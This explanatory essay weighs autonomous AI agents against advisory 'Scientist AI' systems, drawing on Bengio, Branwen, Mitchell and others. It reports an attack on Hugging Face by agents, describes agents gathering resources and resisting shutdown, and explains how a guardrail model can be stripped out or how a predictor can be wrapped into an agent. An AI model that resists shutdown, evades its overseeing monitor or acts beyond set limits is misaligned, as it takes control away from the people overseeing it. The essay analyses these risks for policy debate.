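In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face rank AI systems by how much control people give up. At the lowest level, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the highest, the system can write and run its own code without limits that people set in advance. They argue that risks to people increase with each level, and they want developers to stop before the highest. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 supports their concern. But coding agents already write and run programs, so which agents a ban covered would depend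 on how tight it required their limits to be.

### Finding a drug

Drug discovery shows what people would give up by using an AI that only advises. Software agents already do parts of this research. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes systems that think of hypotheses, design and run experiments in automated laboratories, interpret the results and start again. This kind of "AI scientist" is an agent, so despite the similar name it is the opposite of Bengio's Scientist AI. *An AI Scientist benchmark* (2026), from the British government research agency ARIA, describes one system in which a component called the Director chooses which hypothesis to test next.

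The table compares such an agent with an advisory AI and with people who use ordinary software.

| Step | Agent | Advisory AI | Ordinary software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the disease | People | People | People |
| Propose molecules | Agent | AI, when chemists ask | Chemists, using databases and models |
| Choose which to test | Agent | Chemists, using the AI's estimates | Chemists |
| Make and test them | Agent, through laboratory robots | Laboratory staff | Laboratory staff |
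| Decide what to try next | Agent | Chemists | Chemists |
| Approve tests in patients | Regulators and doctors | Regulators and doctors | Regulators and doctors |

An advisory AI could do much of the difficult thinking. Bengio and colleagues say it could also help choose experiments by estimating how much each would reduce uncertainty. In the example of the two liver theories, testing the drug on liver cells with the gene variant could settle which theory was right, while testing it on cells without the variant would not help. Chemists could see why the system recommended the test and decide whether to run it.

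The agent's main advantage is speed, but how much time it saves depends on how long the other steps take. If a laboratory test takes seven days and chemists need one more to choose the next, replacing the chemists shortens each round from eight days to seven. If the test takes an hour, each round shrinks from 25 hours to one. Trials in patients take years regardless of who chose the molecule. A society could therefore develop new medicines without agents with a fairly modest delay, provided that its advisory AI was about as intelligent.

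### Why companies prefer agents

Waiting for people is far more expensive in software and finance. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) makes the best-known case that advisory systems will lose this competition. Branwen uses Holden Karnofsky's term "tool AI" for a system that only informs people. Karnofsky gave Google Maps as an example because it shows a route but doesn't drive the car.

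Branwen points out that a process's slowest step limits its speed. If a program and a human reviewer each take an hour over a task, replacing the reviewer at most doubles the speed. Once the program needs only a minute, the reviewer takes 60 of the 61 minutes, so replacing them can make the process up to 61 times as fast. The better the AI becomes, the more its owner gains by removing the person. Butler's competing manufacturers are in the same position.

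Branwen also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to learn from, look things up, run experiments and spend more time on hard problems. It can also decide just to answer a question, so the best possible agent is never worse at answering than the best tool. This is true in principle, but it is little help in judging how hard each is to build. Branwen himself calls learning by trial and reward a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch. Language models got most of their general knowledge by predicting a fixed collection of text. Training with rewards has since made them much better at solving problems, which supports Branwen's view more than Bengio's.

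Businesses are already adopting agents. In a McKinsey survey from the summer of 2025, 23 per cent of respondents said their organisations were expanding the use of agents somewhere in the business, and another 39 per cent were experimenting with them. At Anthropic, Claude's share of research work has also grown quickly. Hemmadi (2026) reports that a Toronto start-up, Transformer Lab, is competing with much richer companies after launching a research agent called Primus, which can turn a single question into an academic-style paper.

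According to Infobae, Bengio accepts that leading companies favour agents because they expect quick profits and lower costs. At LawZero's launch he told TIME that people do not need agents to benefit from AI, and that even a cure for cancer would not be worth it if another version of the same AI killed billions. This gives society a reason to refuse agents, but each company still gains by using them. Bengio and colleagues agree that only worldwide coordination can end such a race. They hope governments will find it easier to restrict agents if safer systems can provide many of the same benefits. It seems plausible that safer systems could do this in medicine, but much less so in work where speed matters most.

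Their other reply is to let agents act under the supervision of Scientist AI. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action would do harm and block the action if that probability was too high. It could do this far faster than a person, so companies would lose less by accepting it than by accepting human supervision. But Scientist AI would have to be at least as capable as the agent it checks, and the same requirement applies to Vermeer's hunter AI. Society would still depend on agents, and LawZero would have to keep up with companies that have far more money.

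### Turning a predictor into an agent

A user could also turn Scientist AI into an agent by writing a short program. The program would repeatedly query the system about what a skilled agent would do next to reach some goal, carry out the answer and report the result back. Scientist AI would still have no goals, but together with the program it would pursue the user's goal. If this combined system followed the most effective plan, it might gather resources and resist shutdown for the reasons Omohundro described.

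*Tools want to become agents* adds that a user might get the idea from the system itself. If someone asks for the best plan to reach a goal, the best plan may be to let the AI act, because the AI is a very useful resource. An honest system could still recommend this, because the advice could be correct.

Bengio and his co-authors acknowledge in the 2025 paper that a user could do this by design or by accident. They propose using another copy of Scientist AI as a guardrail to block dangerous questions and answers, and they call for secure storage and laws against misuse. These measures could work while a responsible organisation runs the system, but they would do little against a thief with a complete copy, who could leave out the guardrail. The mathematical result of 2026 does not cover agents built on top of a predictor.

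Even without theft, better predictors could make later agents more dangerous. *LLMs as a planning overhang* argues that future agents will be able to use language models' planning ability from the start. It suggests that researchers might therefore want to speed up work on agents and slow down work on tools, so that agents arrive while that ability is still limited. This makes sense only if nobody can prevent powerful agents from appearing, an assumption Bengio and Aguirre reject.

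Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that engineers could keep a powerful AI passive. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to their book, argues that AIs tend to become more driven as engineers train them to be more effective. The evidence comes from systems that developers reward for completing hard tasks, which is the training Bengio wants to avoid. No one yet knows whether a system trained only to predict could become equally capable without such drives, and LawZero would have to build one to find out.

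### Answers that people act on

An answer can also change events when people believe it. Suppose a trusted system publishes a 90 per cent chance that a bank will fail. Customers withdraw their money, which gives the bank a 90 per cent chance of failing. If the system had published 5 per cent, customers would have left their money in the bank, and its chance of failing would have been 5 per cent. Both forecasts would be accurate once published, so a system trained to be accurate could publish either one, and its choice would greatly change the bank's chance of failing.

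The solution in the 2025 paper is to ask what would happen if nobody saw the prediction. That question has a single answer, and it suits a flood warning, because a town needs to know how many people would drown if they stayed. It is less useful to a bank that wants to know what will happen after the forecast is published. In the 2026 version, a separate program chooses among accurate forecasts according to rules that people can inspect, but whoever writes those rules could gain considerable influence over banks and elections.

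An honest answer to a badly chosen question can also cause harm. A chemist who asks only whether a molecule will kill a tumour may not learn that it damages the heart. LawZero's guardrail would check for harm whether or not the user had asked about it, but people would have to decide which harms to check for and how much risk to accept.

Branwen expects that as people come to trust a tool, they will check its answers less and eventually carry them out automatically. The colonoscopy software in Poland only gave advice, but the doctors may still have lost some of their skill. Advisory AI would therefore preserve human control only if people kept enough skill to recognise a bad answer and were free to reject it.
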